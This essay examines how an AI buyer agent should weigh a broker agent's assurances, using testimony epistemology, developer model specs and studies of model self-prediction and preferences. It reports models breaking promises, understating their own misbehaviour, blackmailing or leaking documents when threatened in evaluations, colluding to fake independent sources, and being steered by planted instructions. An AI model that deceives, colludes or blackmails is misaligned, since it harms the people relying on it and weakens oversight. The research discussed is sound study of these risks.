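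In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research also set aside whether AI agents have justified beliefs and look at how the agents affect what others know. They want a trustworthy agent to demonstrate its competence, behave as an honest and intellectually humble person would, and make falsifiable claims. It should be able to say when its conclusion would no longer hold. For the broker, this would mean naming the bid at which it would resell. If it answers that no bid is high enough, a single resale can prove it wrong, whereas "I treat all customers fairly" rules out very little. Marchal and colleagues also want evaluators to test how well agents judge other agents' trustworthiness, which few current tests do.

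If the broker's statement is a forecast, it matters little whether it counts as testimony, because the buyer can use a forecast from a reliable instrument. The question matters more for a promise, which has to bind someone.

### Training as a substitute for Reid's disposition

A language model does not have the natural tendency to tell the truth that Reid found in people, but a developer can try to instill one through training. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it to train them. It sets a higher standard of honesty than most people follow. Claude should not tell even white lies, and should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This standard has a practical reason too, since Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems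 harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

"Anyone" seems to include other agents. Anthropic's example of honesty towards the other side in a negotiation concerns a human, but the company also wants Claude to keep the same core values when the other side is an AI system. So at least one developer intends its AI to have something like Reid's disposition, including towards machines.

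The buyer would be unwise to assume that the broker has it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and in the games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* frontier models readily broke their promises. The buyer may not even know whose model the broker runs on. Marchal and colleagues worry that an agent surrounded by other agents might learn that deceiving them or withholding information is the best way to reach its goals. They suggest penalising an agent in training if it succeeds by misleading a person or another agent.

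Even if a broker were honest, it might be wrong about what it would do. Reid's ordinary witness has usually seen what he reports, but measurements of models' self-knowledge give much less reason to assume that a broker understands its own policy accurately.

Training a model to use its judgement may lead to better decisions, but it can also make the model's policy harder to report, because an agent that weighs each case as it comes has less to disclose in advance. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, though they accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* likewise calls for good judgement in situations that a model's instructions do not cover. Askell and Carlsmith do favour firm rules where a lack of commitment would give others a reason to manipulate the model.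 A reservation that rivals would gain from undoing seems to be one of those cases.

Tyler Burge's argument that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source applies less well to AI speakers than Reid's does. A language model writes intelligible sentences because it learned from human writing, and it could produce the broker's assurance even if nothing in its policy matched it. According to Marchal and colleagues, current agents pursue accuracy mainly as a means to something else, such as a reward in training. The clarity of the broker's assurance therefore gives the buyer little evidence that it is true.

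### Cheap checks and the regress

Coady argued against Hume that nobody can check enough testimony to show that it is generally reliable. A buyer agent can check far more than a person can. In a few minutes, it could ask the broker its question in a thousand different wordings, search for complaints, and ask fifty other agents about the broker. Coady's objection is weaker when applied to machines, to the extent that it depends on how little one person can observe.

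The checks can still be circular, because complaints and references are also testimony. The thousand answers show how consistently the broker gives its assurance, but a stock assurance would be perfectly consistent. The fifty agents may not be independent either. Marchal and colleagues warn that agents might collude to create content that appears to come from several independent sources, and that reliance on agents with overlapping training data could make everyone's information more alike. Suppose a reviewing agent wrongly approves a dishonest broker 20% of the time. Three reviewers with independent errors would all approve it 0.8% of the time, while three copies of one model that make the same mistakes would all approve it 20% of the time.

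The regress stops when the buyer relies on evidence other than a report, such as the outcome of its own past reservation or a test on a copy of the broker. The ability to run such a test is an advantage of dealing with machines, because nobody can copy a human landlord to see how the copy responds to a large offer for his flat. But the buyer can run the test only if the broker's owner allows access.

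Strict reductionism is also hard to apply to the buyer, because almost everything a language model has learned about sellers comes from text that people wrote. Nearly all its reasons for trusting a seller therefore depend on testimony. Fricker, who lets children begin with simple trust, would have to make a similar allowance for a model's training.

### Who stands behind the assurance

The assurance view depends on a speaker's guarantee. If Sparrow and Flenady are right, the broker cannot give one, so a person has to. The data centre's owner is the obvious candidate but may know nothing about the conversation. Sparrow and Flenady expect people who vouch for a machine to have some way of telling whether it works properly, and they worry that it would be unjust to hold people to claims they could not stand behind. An owner who started renting the model last month and has never tested how it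 handles competing bids could reasonably object on those grounds.

However, the owner can make the broker's sentence true by changing the booking software so that it never resells a reserved block, whereas a doctor who vouches for a diagnostic program cannot make its diagnosis true. An owner who agrees to honour whatever the broker promises therefore gives the buyer more assurance than one who merely praises the model. If the owner's terms of service disclaim everything the broker says, the buyer should treat the sentence as a forecast from an unknown machine, even if it sounds like a promise.

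### What suspicion costs

The risk of being swindled is a stronger reason for default suspicion in machines than in people, because copies of the same agent share the same weaknesses. A swindler who finds a sentence that persuades one copy of a buyer agent can use it on the rest, whereas a trick that fools one person may fail on the next. Marchal and colleagues describe current models as still highly susceptible to attackers who plant misleading data or hidden instructions in the material the models retrieve.

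But a buyer that demands proof before every reservation loses blocks that honest brokers would have kept for it. This hurts new brokers most, because they cannot build a record until somebody deals with them without one. The agents in Anthropic's employee market would probably have made far fewer deals if each had demanded proof of what the other would do. Those agents all worked for colleagues, though, so the market is weak evidence about dealing with strangers.

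Checking everything can also cancel the benefit of having other agents. If an agent divides a job among 20 subagents, each returns 50 statements, and it verifies all 1,000 by redoing the work, it might as well not have delegated. Marchal and colleagues propose a less drastic approach, a shared protocol that logs each query with the asking agent's credentials and purpose. The answering agent would sign its reply and summarise how it reached it, and a third agent could use the logs to settle disputes. They admit this would be difficult to scale. It would also be more useful to the buyer for making a complaint on Friday than for finding capacity on Thursday night.

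### Believing machines about everything except themselves

A suspicious hearer may also be inconsistent, if it accepts what an AI says about the world but dismisses what the AI says about itself. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) argues that people do this with reports of inner states. We treat a thermometer as a mere source of information and check its calibration. We treat chatbots more like informants, in that we challenge them, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive. But if a chatbot says that it finds a problem interesting, we dismiss this as something it learned to say in training. Petruzella points out that training also shaped what it says about the Battle of Hastings, so training alone can't justify believing one statement and ignoring the other. He argues that reports about inner states deserve the same kind of evaluation as other testimony,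 not that they are true.

Petruzella discusses a serious objection to this at length. A model's statement about the Battle of Hastings has a traceable connection to evidence, because the model learned from historians who studied the battle. But the writing a model learns from describes only human feelings, so it gives the model words for reporting its own feelings but no access to them. Petruzella replies that human reports of feelings have no such external source either, and that we trust a model's factual statements because we can check them, not because anyone has traced their origin. The second reply seems to me to concede a good deal, because it leaves checkability as a reason to treat factual statements and reports of feelings differently.

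Policy reports are easier to check than reports of feelings, and Petruzella places them in a separate category. When a model says that it is "designed to be helpful", people tend to take this as a description of how its developers configured it. His main criticism concerns claims about feelings and experience, so it only partly applies to policy reports. It would apply to a buyer that believes the broker about a block's size and location but ignores its account of its policy on the ground that a machine has no inner self to report on. The broker can resell a block, and correctly describe when it would, without having an inner life.

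The criticism would not apply to a buyer that gives the broker's forecasts less weight because models have a poor record of predicting their own behaviour. Petruzella accepts lowering trust in this way, and gives the example of trusting a mathematician about mathematics but not about cooking. The buyer can also consider where the broker gets its information. The broker may get the size of the block from an inventory database, and a written rule from instructions it can read. It has no comparable source for a forecast of how it would behave where no rule applies, so that forecast deserves a lower starting level of trust. The broker could still lie about any of the three.

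Petruzella also recommends giving a model's affirmations and denials of inner states equal weight at first, since training shapes both. When the model is describing its policies, the buyer has good reason to weigh them unequally. A broker that says "I would resell your block" loses a customer, while one that says "I would honour your reservation" wins one, so the admission deserves more belief. The buyer should treat a human seller the same way, so this isn't prejudice against machines. Petruzella's advice to reassess conclusions when a system changes significantly applies to policies unchanged, since a new model may give the same assurance but have a different policy.

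### What developers tell their models about other agents

The big developers' published documents deal more with which instructions a model should follow than with whom it should believe. Anthropic uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to. These are Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. An agent that negotiates for someone else is not a principal, even if it is another copy of Claude. Claude does not have to follow that agent's instructions, and should treat instructions in documents or search results as information. Likewise, when Claude directs subagents that are copies of itself, it gives them instructions as an operator or user would, but treats what they send back as information.

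Anthropic mostly leaves Claude to judge from context how much to believe. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. It should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, and may treat them with suspicion if they prove adversarial or ill-intentioned. Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a user's message includes text purportedly from the operator, Claude should be wary of it if it would loosen Claude's restrictions, but can follow it if it calls for more caution. The buyer could use a similar rule and require more evidence for a report that implies it can stop looking for other blocks than for one that implies it should keep looking.

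OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an updated chain of command for resolving conflicting instructions, and a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. One of the five values is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and does and where it is uncertain. A broker that followed this would not give an unqualified "I would" if it was unsure what it would do.

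The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, that models should assume tool outputs and quoted text contain untrusted data, and treat any instructions in them as information. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the second version's order of authority as platform, developer, user, guideline and, last, untrusted text. The current Spec probably keeps the same general approach, since Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) calls it philosophically and practically similar to its predecessor. Like Anthropic, OpenAI concedes that its models fall short, stating that production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

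A hearer that refuses every order can still be too quick to believe what it is told. Rules about instructions protect the buyer if the broker tells it to cancel its other reservations, but not if the broker says that cancelling would be safe and the buyer believes this and decides to cancel.

### Three rules in three settings

A developer could build one of three defaults into the buyer. The first, "trust unless there is doubt", applies the anti-reductionist view. The second, "distrust unless there is proof", demands more than reductionism does, since a reductionist wants positive reasons and these can fall well short of proof. It is closer to Sparrow and Flenady's position that a machine's word has no weight of its own, though they would accept a qualified person's backing in place of proof. The third varies the default with the setting. Fricker does roughly this when she presumes competence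 on some subjects and not others, and Lackey when she draws reasons from the context and the type of speaker. Greco similarly sets different standards for a recruiter and a parent.

| Default | Two agents with one principal | Known trading partner | Anonymous agent in an open market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust unless there is doubt | Believe the report | Believe it, even on matters the record does not cover | Believe it, unless anonymity and motive count as doubts |
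| Distrust unless there is proof | Check everything | Ask for proof despite the record | Make no deal without proof |
| Vary with the setting | Presume honesty, check self-knowledge | Believe what the record supports | Withhold belief and look for evidence |

Suppose the buyer's company also runs a scheduling agent, which says it would hold Thursday's job until nine if the capacity came late. The two agents have the same principal, so the scheduler has no customer to win by misreporting. Trusting it will usually work, and checking everything would waste much of the benefit of having a second agent. But the scheduler may be wrong about itself, or may have read false information that an outsider planted in a document. If both agents run on the same model, the buyer may also find the scheduler's mistakes plausible. Presuming honesty but testing the scheduler's forecasts seems a better default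 here than trusting everything or checking everything.

With a known trading partner, the buyer has a record to use. Suppose the broker has delivered 40 blocks, six of which attracted a higher bid after the buyer had reserved them. Only those six show what the broker does when it could resell for more. The trusting rule doesn't require the buyer to separate them from the other 34, and the suspicious rule discards all 40 as proof of nothing. A broker that resold half the time when a better bid came in would deliver all six less than 2% of the time, so the buyer can practically rule that out. A broker that resold one time in ten would deliver all six about 53% of the time, so the buyer can't rule that out. If the owner has since changed the model, the record still counts if the booking software prevented the resale of those six blocks. If the old model made the decision, the buyer has to start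 again.

An anonymous agent gains from being believed, may have nobody responsible for it, and can return under another name after breaking its word. Perrine's answer to the alien's diary applies here, since an experienced hearer who knows it has never met this kind of speaker has a reason to doubt what the speaker says. A careful version of the trusting rule therefore withholds belief, as the suspicious rule does, but the two rules still lead to different behaviour. A buyer following the suspicious rule leaves if the agent cannot prove what it would do, while one following the trusting rule can keep talking and accept evidence short of proof.

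I think the variable default is the best of the three, because it lets the buyer cooperate with a colleague with little checking, without giving a stranger the same trust. But the buyer has to know which setting it is in. A stranger can gain a higher starting level of trust with one false sentence, by claiming to be the trading partner's new agent or a subagent of the buyer's own company. So the buyer should identify the speaker by something other than the speaker's word, such as the account or connection that the buyer's own company set up. Here the reductionists' demand for independent reasons seems right, even for a hearer that is otherwise trusting.

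## Checking whether the speaker knows its own policy

If language models generally predict their own behaviour badly, even an honest broker's assurance is weak evidence, and the buyer has an undercutting defeater.

Researchers can measure how well a model knows its own policy through self-prediction, scoring the model's forecasts of its own behaviour against what it then does. The near-zero correlation that Blandfort and Pawar reported in September 2026 comes from such an experiment. It was much larger than earlier ones and had controls that show whether a correct forecast reflects knowledge of the particular model.

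### Forecasts about oneself and about AI in general

The experiment used nine evaluations, most of which give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In one, a user insists that a correct answer is wrong. In another, an exam awards more points for an option the model believes is false, and in a third, a prompt presses the model to lie. Two evaluations give the model tools. One tests whether it picks a forbidden tool under pressure, and the other tests whether it resorts to blackmail or leaks documents when its goals are threatened. Another two use a simulated airline desk where customers demand changes that the airline's policy forbids. One counts violations, and the other counts how often the model hands the customer to a human. The last two measure demographic bias in decisions such as loans, and accuracy on exam questions. Six of the twelve model entries were small and mid-sized models. The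 other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with reasoning off and with reasoning set low.

Each evaluation measures the rate of a behavior under several conditions. When the user disputes correct answers, for example, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer. The model reads a description of the situation and predicts how many times out of 100 it would give in. Its score is the correlation between these predictions and the measured rates, so it scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often. A model that makes the same prediction for every subject scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B did this, predicting that it would never give in.

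A positive correlation would not be enough to show self-knowledge, because someone who had never used Llama could guess that an AI gives in more often on obscure points of law than on simple arithmetic. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared each model's answers about itself with three other predictors of its behaviour: its answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", other models' answers about themselves, and the average measured behaviour of the other models. If a model knows something particular about itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than the first two do. The third mainly shows how much behaviour the models have in common.

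| What predicts the model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its forecast about itself, from a description | +0.04 |
| Its forecast about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| Its forecast about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| An outside model's forecast, given the same rates | +0.28 |
| Its forecast about itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
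| Its forecast about AI agents in general, given the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, given the exact test items | +0.35 |
| Its behaviour in invented scenarios | +0.14 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Models made better forecasts when they saw the exact items. Asking about the model itself didn't help; the general question did slightly better, by 0.03, which is well within the margin of error. The models' forecasts about themselves also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as their own (+0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and state it in the first person. However, forecasts from the exact items added a little to what other models' behaviour already predicted (partial correlation +0.12), which could reflect self-knowledge or just better reading of the items.

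Results varied widely between evaluations, which the averages don't show. On exam accuracy, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing. On the airline policy test, the share was about 97%. That test is also the closest to the buyer's problem, since it involves a commercial agent with rules to follow and a customer who wants an exception. Forecasts from a description scored +0.01 there, and forecasts from the test items scored +0.11. Forecasts from other models' behaviour, which were useful on average, scored −0.09. These figures are rough, because each rests on only seven conditions per model, and the models saw only the opening of what became a long conversation. Still, the models differed in how they treated the airline's rules, and they could not predict those differences.

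The one clear effect of naming the model was to make the forecasts more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models forecast a rate for themselves that was on average 0.15 lower (15 cases in every 100) than their forecast for AI agents in general. The understatement of 0.19 mentioned earlier is the gap between the models' forecasts and their measured behaviour. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is to the model's credit, naming the model raised the forecast. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison with AI agents in general after seeing the results, so it is less secure than the analyses they had specified in advance.

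In the forbidden-tool evaluation, every model said that it would never use the tool, whatever the condition. Suppose brokers answer in the same way, so that those that would resell are as likely to say "I would honour your reservation" as those that would not. The likelihood ratio of the sentence, which is the probability that a faithful broker says it divided by the probability that an unfaithful one does, is then 1. A buyer that hears it should keep the level of trust it started with, which is the strongest effect an undercutting defeater can have.

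The wording of the question may partly explain the denials. A "would you" question tends to elicit a statement of policy, while a question about agents in general elicits an estimate of frequency. When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question, the share of answers that were exactly zero fell from 72% to 49%. They also tried a survey method for embarrassing questions, in which the model reports only how many items on a list it would do, not which ones. The resulting forecasts did not correlate with behaviour, which suggests ignorance more than concealment, though the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

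### Larger models and extra training

A broker running on a bigger model may not know itself much better. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the frontier models' forecasts from a description scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models' forecasts. The confidence interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. When shown the exact items, the frontier models scored +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32, but the frontier models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general. Reasoning helped similarly whether the question was about the model itself or about agents in general. Stronger models have come out since, and a new test is needed to know whether the result holds for them.

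The scoring is unfair to well-behaved models in one way. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed anyone or took any other harmful action in the 24 conditions of that evaluation, with 20 runs of each. If they said they would never do it, they were right, at least about the test. But Blandfort and Pawar left these cases out because the models' behavior never varied, so there were no differences to predict. Similarly, a broker that never resells and says so may be telling the truth, but the buyer can't tell from the statement alone because a worse broker would say the same.

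Training may explain why size makes so little difference. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out that the usual training methods reward models for knowing about the outside world and succeeding at tasks, but never for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation. A developer could add such a reward. Blandfort and Pawar tried something similar by finetuning four models on records of their own behaviour, which measured how strongly each model leaned towards answering "yes" regardless of the question. After finetuning, the correlation between DeepSeek V4 Flash's forecasts of this tendency and its behaviour rose from −0.17 to +0.72.

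However, finetuning also changed the tendency the models were learning to predict. It shifted by an average of 0.04 in DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's forecasts therefore partly described its behaviour before the training. Finetuning again on new records could shift the behaviour again. The improvement in prediction also did not extend widely to other kinds of behaviour. If the data centre's owner advertises a broker trained to predict its own behaviour, the buyer should ask whether anyone measured that behaviour again after the training, and whether the measurements included competing bids.

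### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Several experiments are more favourable to self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best known, in which Felix Binder and colleagues finetuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on data about the first one's behaviour. The first model was more accurate than the second at predicting the first model's behaviour. This suggests that it had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same data lacks.

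In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note that the first model could have succeeded by simulating its own response, without any representation of its internal states. This matters to a theory of introspection but matters little to the buyer, because a broker that could run Wednesday's bid through itself and report the outcome would give the buyer the information it wants.

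*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned models to have particular tendencies, such as making risky choices, and found that the models could describe those tendencies when asked. A model may detect a newly trained tendency more easily than one it has always had. Similarly, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) that three tools for reading a model's internal activity, which had helped expose implanted quirks in earlier work, did not improve predictions of naturally occurring behaviour.

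In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, tested introspection by changing a model's internal state directly. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept such as "all caps" produces, injected it into the model during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best injection location and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before writing anything that could have revealed it to them.

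Lindsey requires a self-report to be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. The buyer needs the broker's assurance to be grounded in the same way. An assurance that stays the same when the owner changes the resale policy is not grounded in the policy, even when it happens to be true.

Singh and colleagues question how much the injection experiment shows, because the model faced only normal and injected trials and could have succeeded by noticing that something was odd. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept, and four open-weight models often reported these as injections. They could not repeat the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable, and noticing a strange thought now is quite different from knowing how one would treat a customer later.

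Models do better at explaining a particular decision they have just made. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each would decide about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The improvement is a share of the largest improvement possible:

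gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, for instance, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A buyer that had read the first explanation would have confidently but wrongly predicted that GPT-5.2 would let the car continue again.

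Models are worse at saying what would change their decisions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* reports that when DeepSeek-R1 70B was asked for the smallest change to a house's details that would flip its judgement about the price, only 21% of the changes it proposed did so. Telling it to first predict its own response to each candidate change raised this to just 23%. So if the broker names a bid at which it would resell, the true figure may be quite different. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at naming changes that alter their decisions, so size may help here even if it does not help with forecasting rates.

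Researchers still disagree about whether a model has any advantage over a well-informed outsider in predicting its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. They trained each model on data about itself and on data about the other, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. This conflicts with Binder's result and is in tension with Mayne and Kang's, though both models were small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

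### Stated preferences and actual choices

The buyer could also ask the broker what it values. If the broker ranks keeping its word above earning more money, it might keep the reservation.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference at the UK AI Security Institute, using five frontier models. They asked each model to choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, and ranked the recipients by its choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model which of two recipients a user should give to, and ranked them again by its recommendations. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models were also more reluctant to recommend either recipient when they liked the pair less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

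The link was much weaker when the models performed tasks. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no reliable difference. For the model with the strongest link, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks with tools, the researchers found no effect, but they had too few runs to detect a small one.

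"Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" are nearly the same question, so it is not surprising that a model answers them alike. A broker that says it values reliability will therefore probably advise the buyer to be reliable, but its statement is weaker evidence about whether it will turn down a higher bid. Blandfort and Pawar also object that studies of this kind do not check whether other models' preferences would have predicted the behaviour equally well.

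Research on money supports the same conclusion. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions about their preferences to predict how they would play the last round of several games. The predictions were most consistently inaccurate about the model's own monetary payoff, which is the part of the broker's behaviour that worries the buyer.

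The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract with how they chose in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers counted only its firm answers. The forced answers had included many weak preferences that did little to predict its choices.

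Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas had the opposite effect. Many models then rarely took a side, and the few remaining choices gave correlations near zero or below. Two researchers could therefore ask the same model about the same values and reach opposite conclusions about whether it acts on them. The buyer's case resembles the version in which the abstract answers are free and the choices are forced, because the broker can say "it depends" on Monday but must either resell the block or keep it on Wednesday.

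Reminding a model of its stated values did not reliably make it follow them. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, many models' choices matched the ranking less well, and the Claude models consistently got worse. A buyer should not expect much from asking the broker to keep its assurance in mind.

### One answer or a rate across situations

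Much of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from differences in what the models had to predict. In Binder's method, a model predicts some feature of its response to a single prompt, such as the second word. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a rate across a family of situations. To test whether this difference matters, they trained four models Binder's way on 30,000 examples. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the correlation for its rate forecasts went from +0.18 to +0.19. Qwen3 30B improved from 34.2% to 70.2% on single responses, and from +0.13 to +0.20 on rates.

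Blandfort and Pawar suggest a possible explanation. When a model reads a prompt, the computation that would produce its response is already under way, and training can teach the model to report on it. But no single computation contains how often the model behaves in a given way across thousands of prompts. A diner can say what they would order from the menu in front of them, but they need to remember other dinners to say how often they order fish, and a model does not ordinarily remember its other conversations.

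The buyer's question, "what would you do if someone offered more?", leaves open how much more, who is offering, how the bidder argues and what the owner has said in the meantime. To answer it, the broker would have to estimate how it behaves over all the ways Wednesday could go. Models do this badly, which is a reason to disregard such a forecast almost entirely. That reason is weaker when the forecast is about a fully described case, and it hardly applies when the broker is reading out a rule from its instructions.

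A broker's forecast can be fairly accurate because of general knowledge about AI agents, yet not help a buyer choose between brokers. If all brokers use the same general knowledge, they will give similar answers, and the buyer won't learn which is more likely to keep the reservation.

### What to ask, and when to look elsewhere

The buyer should first ask what the broker's answer is based on. If it is based on a written rule, the buyer can ask for the exact wording and the exceptions. If the broker is making a promise, the buyer should ask whether the promise will appear in the booking record, because the copy of the model that handles Wednesday's bid may not have access to Monday's conversation. The buyer needs to find out how accurately the broker predicts its own behaviour only if the answer is a forecast.

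When asking for a forecast, the buyer should describe one case in full. For example, a returning customer could offer 30% more at noon on Wednesday and threaten to go elsewhere, when the owner has left no instructions. The buyer should let the broker answer "it depends" and then ask what it depends on. It can also ask for the broker's reasons, use them to predict what the broker would say about a bid 60% higher, and then ask about that bid. If the prediction is wrong, the stated reasons are a poor guide, but a correct prediction would show only that the broker's words are consistent.

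A model's comparison of two situations is a better guide to its behaviour than its forecast for each one. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations was more likely to make them misbehave, the answers had a correlation of +0.22 with behaviour, against +0.04 when the models forecast their rate of misbehaviour in each situation. The buyer could ask whether the broker would be more likely to resell to an old customer or to a very high bidder, and then avoid reserving when a bid from the riskier of the two is likely.

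The question should be worded neutrally. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted, on average, that it would show one behaviour 75% of the time, but this fell to zero when the description stated that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points. "Would you cheat me if you got a better offer?" is therefore a bad question. Pressing for a confession is also a bad idea, because prompts that pushed models to admit to more misbehaviour made their forecasts less accurate.

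If the broker still answers "never", the buyer should ask another model, or itself, how many of 100 capable AI agents selling capacity under these instructions would resell the block. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, such estimates about agents in general were at least as accurate as models' forecasts about themselves and understated misbehaviour much less. When the models could see the exact items, the average error fell from −0.09 to −0.02. The buyer can use the estimate to judge how risky this kind of deal is, and so whether it needs a backup, but not to choose between brokers. On the airline policy test, where models differed most, the estimates had no predictive value.

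To judge this particular broker, the buyer needs the broker's record and should read it without asking the broker to interpret it. Models that saw their own measured rates predicted their rates in the remaining conditions less well (+0.19) than an outside model that saw the same rates (+0.28). On the airline policy test, the outside model's forecasts from the record scored −0.12, so a good record with one kind of request may be little help in predicting how the broker will handle another. If the broker has no record, the next best evidence is the measured behaviour of similar models, except where such models are known to differ. The buyer also needs to know whether a record is genuine, and certified test results can help establish that.

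If the buyer has access to a copy of the broker, the buyer could also invent scenarios and watch what the copy does. This method predicted poorly in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, although it sounds better than asking. A separate model turned the description of each condition into 25 short scripts, the model under test played each one twice, and a third model judged what it did. The correlation between behaviour in the scripts and behaviour in the real evaluation was only +0.14, and the model misbehaved less in the scripts than on the real items. Showing the scriptwriting model some of the real items did not help (the correlation was +0.11).

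Invented scenarios worked well in the evaluation with blackmail and leaks, where the correlation was +0.56. The correlation fell to +0.27 when the scriptwriter saw the original material. The scripts then looked like the original, a session with an email inbox, but usually lacked the pressure that had made models misbehave. In one scenario where doing nothing would let someone die, models behaved well in nearly all the imitations, although some had failed in up to 85% of runs of the original.

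A buyer with a copy of the broker should therefore change as little as possible when testing it. The buyer can replay a real negotiation with the broker's actual instructions and tools, and alter only the bid. Karvonen and colleagues use this method to investigate behaviour. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, and the researchers suspected that parameters named "max" and "min" had caused the error. When they renamed the parameters and ran the prompt again, the error appeared in one of 30 responses. An investigation with several such experiments cost them one or two dollars, a small expense before relying on a block of computing capacity.

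## Checking whether the speaker gains by misreporting

A broker that knows exactly when it would resell a block can still tell the buyer something else. The buyer can't see what the broker knows, but it can often work out what the broker would gain by misreporting it. Economists have found that how much a hearer can learn from such a speaker depends mainly on how far the two sides' interests diverge.

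### When free words carry information

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A speaker knows a fact that the hearer doesn't and sends a message, and the hearer then acts. The message itself doesn't affect either side's payoff. In the broker's case, the fact could be r, the chance that it would deliver the block. The buyer considers every value of r from 0 to 1 equally likely and wants its reliance on the broker to equal r, where 0 means arranging a full backup and 1 means arranging none. The broker wants the buyer's reliance to be slightly higher, at r + b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the buyer's actual reliance and the level that side wants.

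If the buyer believed exact figures, the broker would exaggerate them, so only a coarser message can be credible. With b = 0.1, suppose the broker says "low" when r is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The buyer then relies on the broker to degree 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", the middle of each range. A broker with r = 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so brokers below 0.3 do better by saying "low" and those above do better by saying "high". With two grades, the dividing line is 1/2 − 2b. If b is only 0.02, the broker can credibly use as many as five grades, but once b reaches 0.25, the buyer can learn nothing from any message.

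If brokers want the reservation whatever r is, their messages can't distinguish even two grades, because every broker would send whichever message wins the customer. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) summarise the theory similarly in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*: cheap talk can help players cooperate when their incentives align, but it has no credibility of its own when the speaker's interests diverge from the message.

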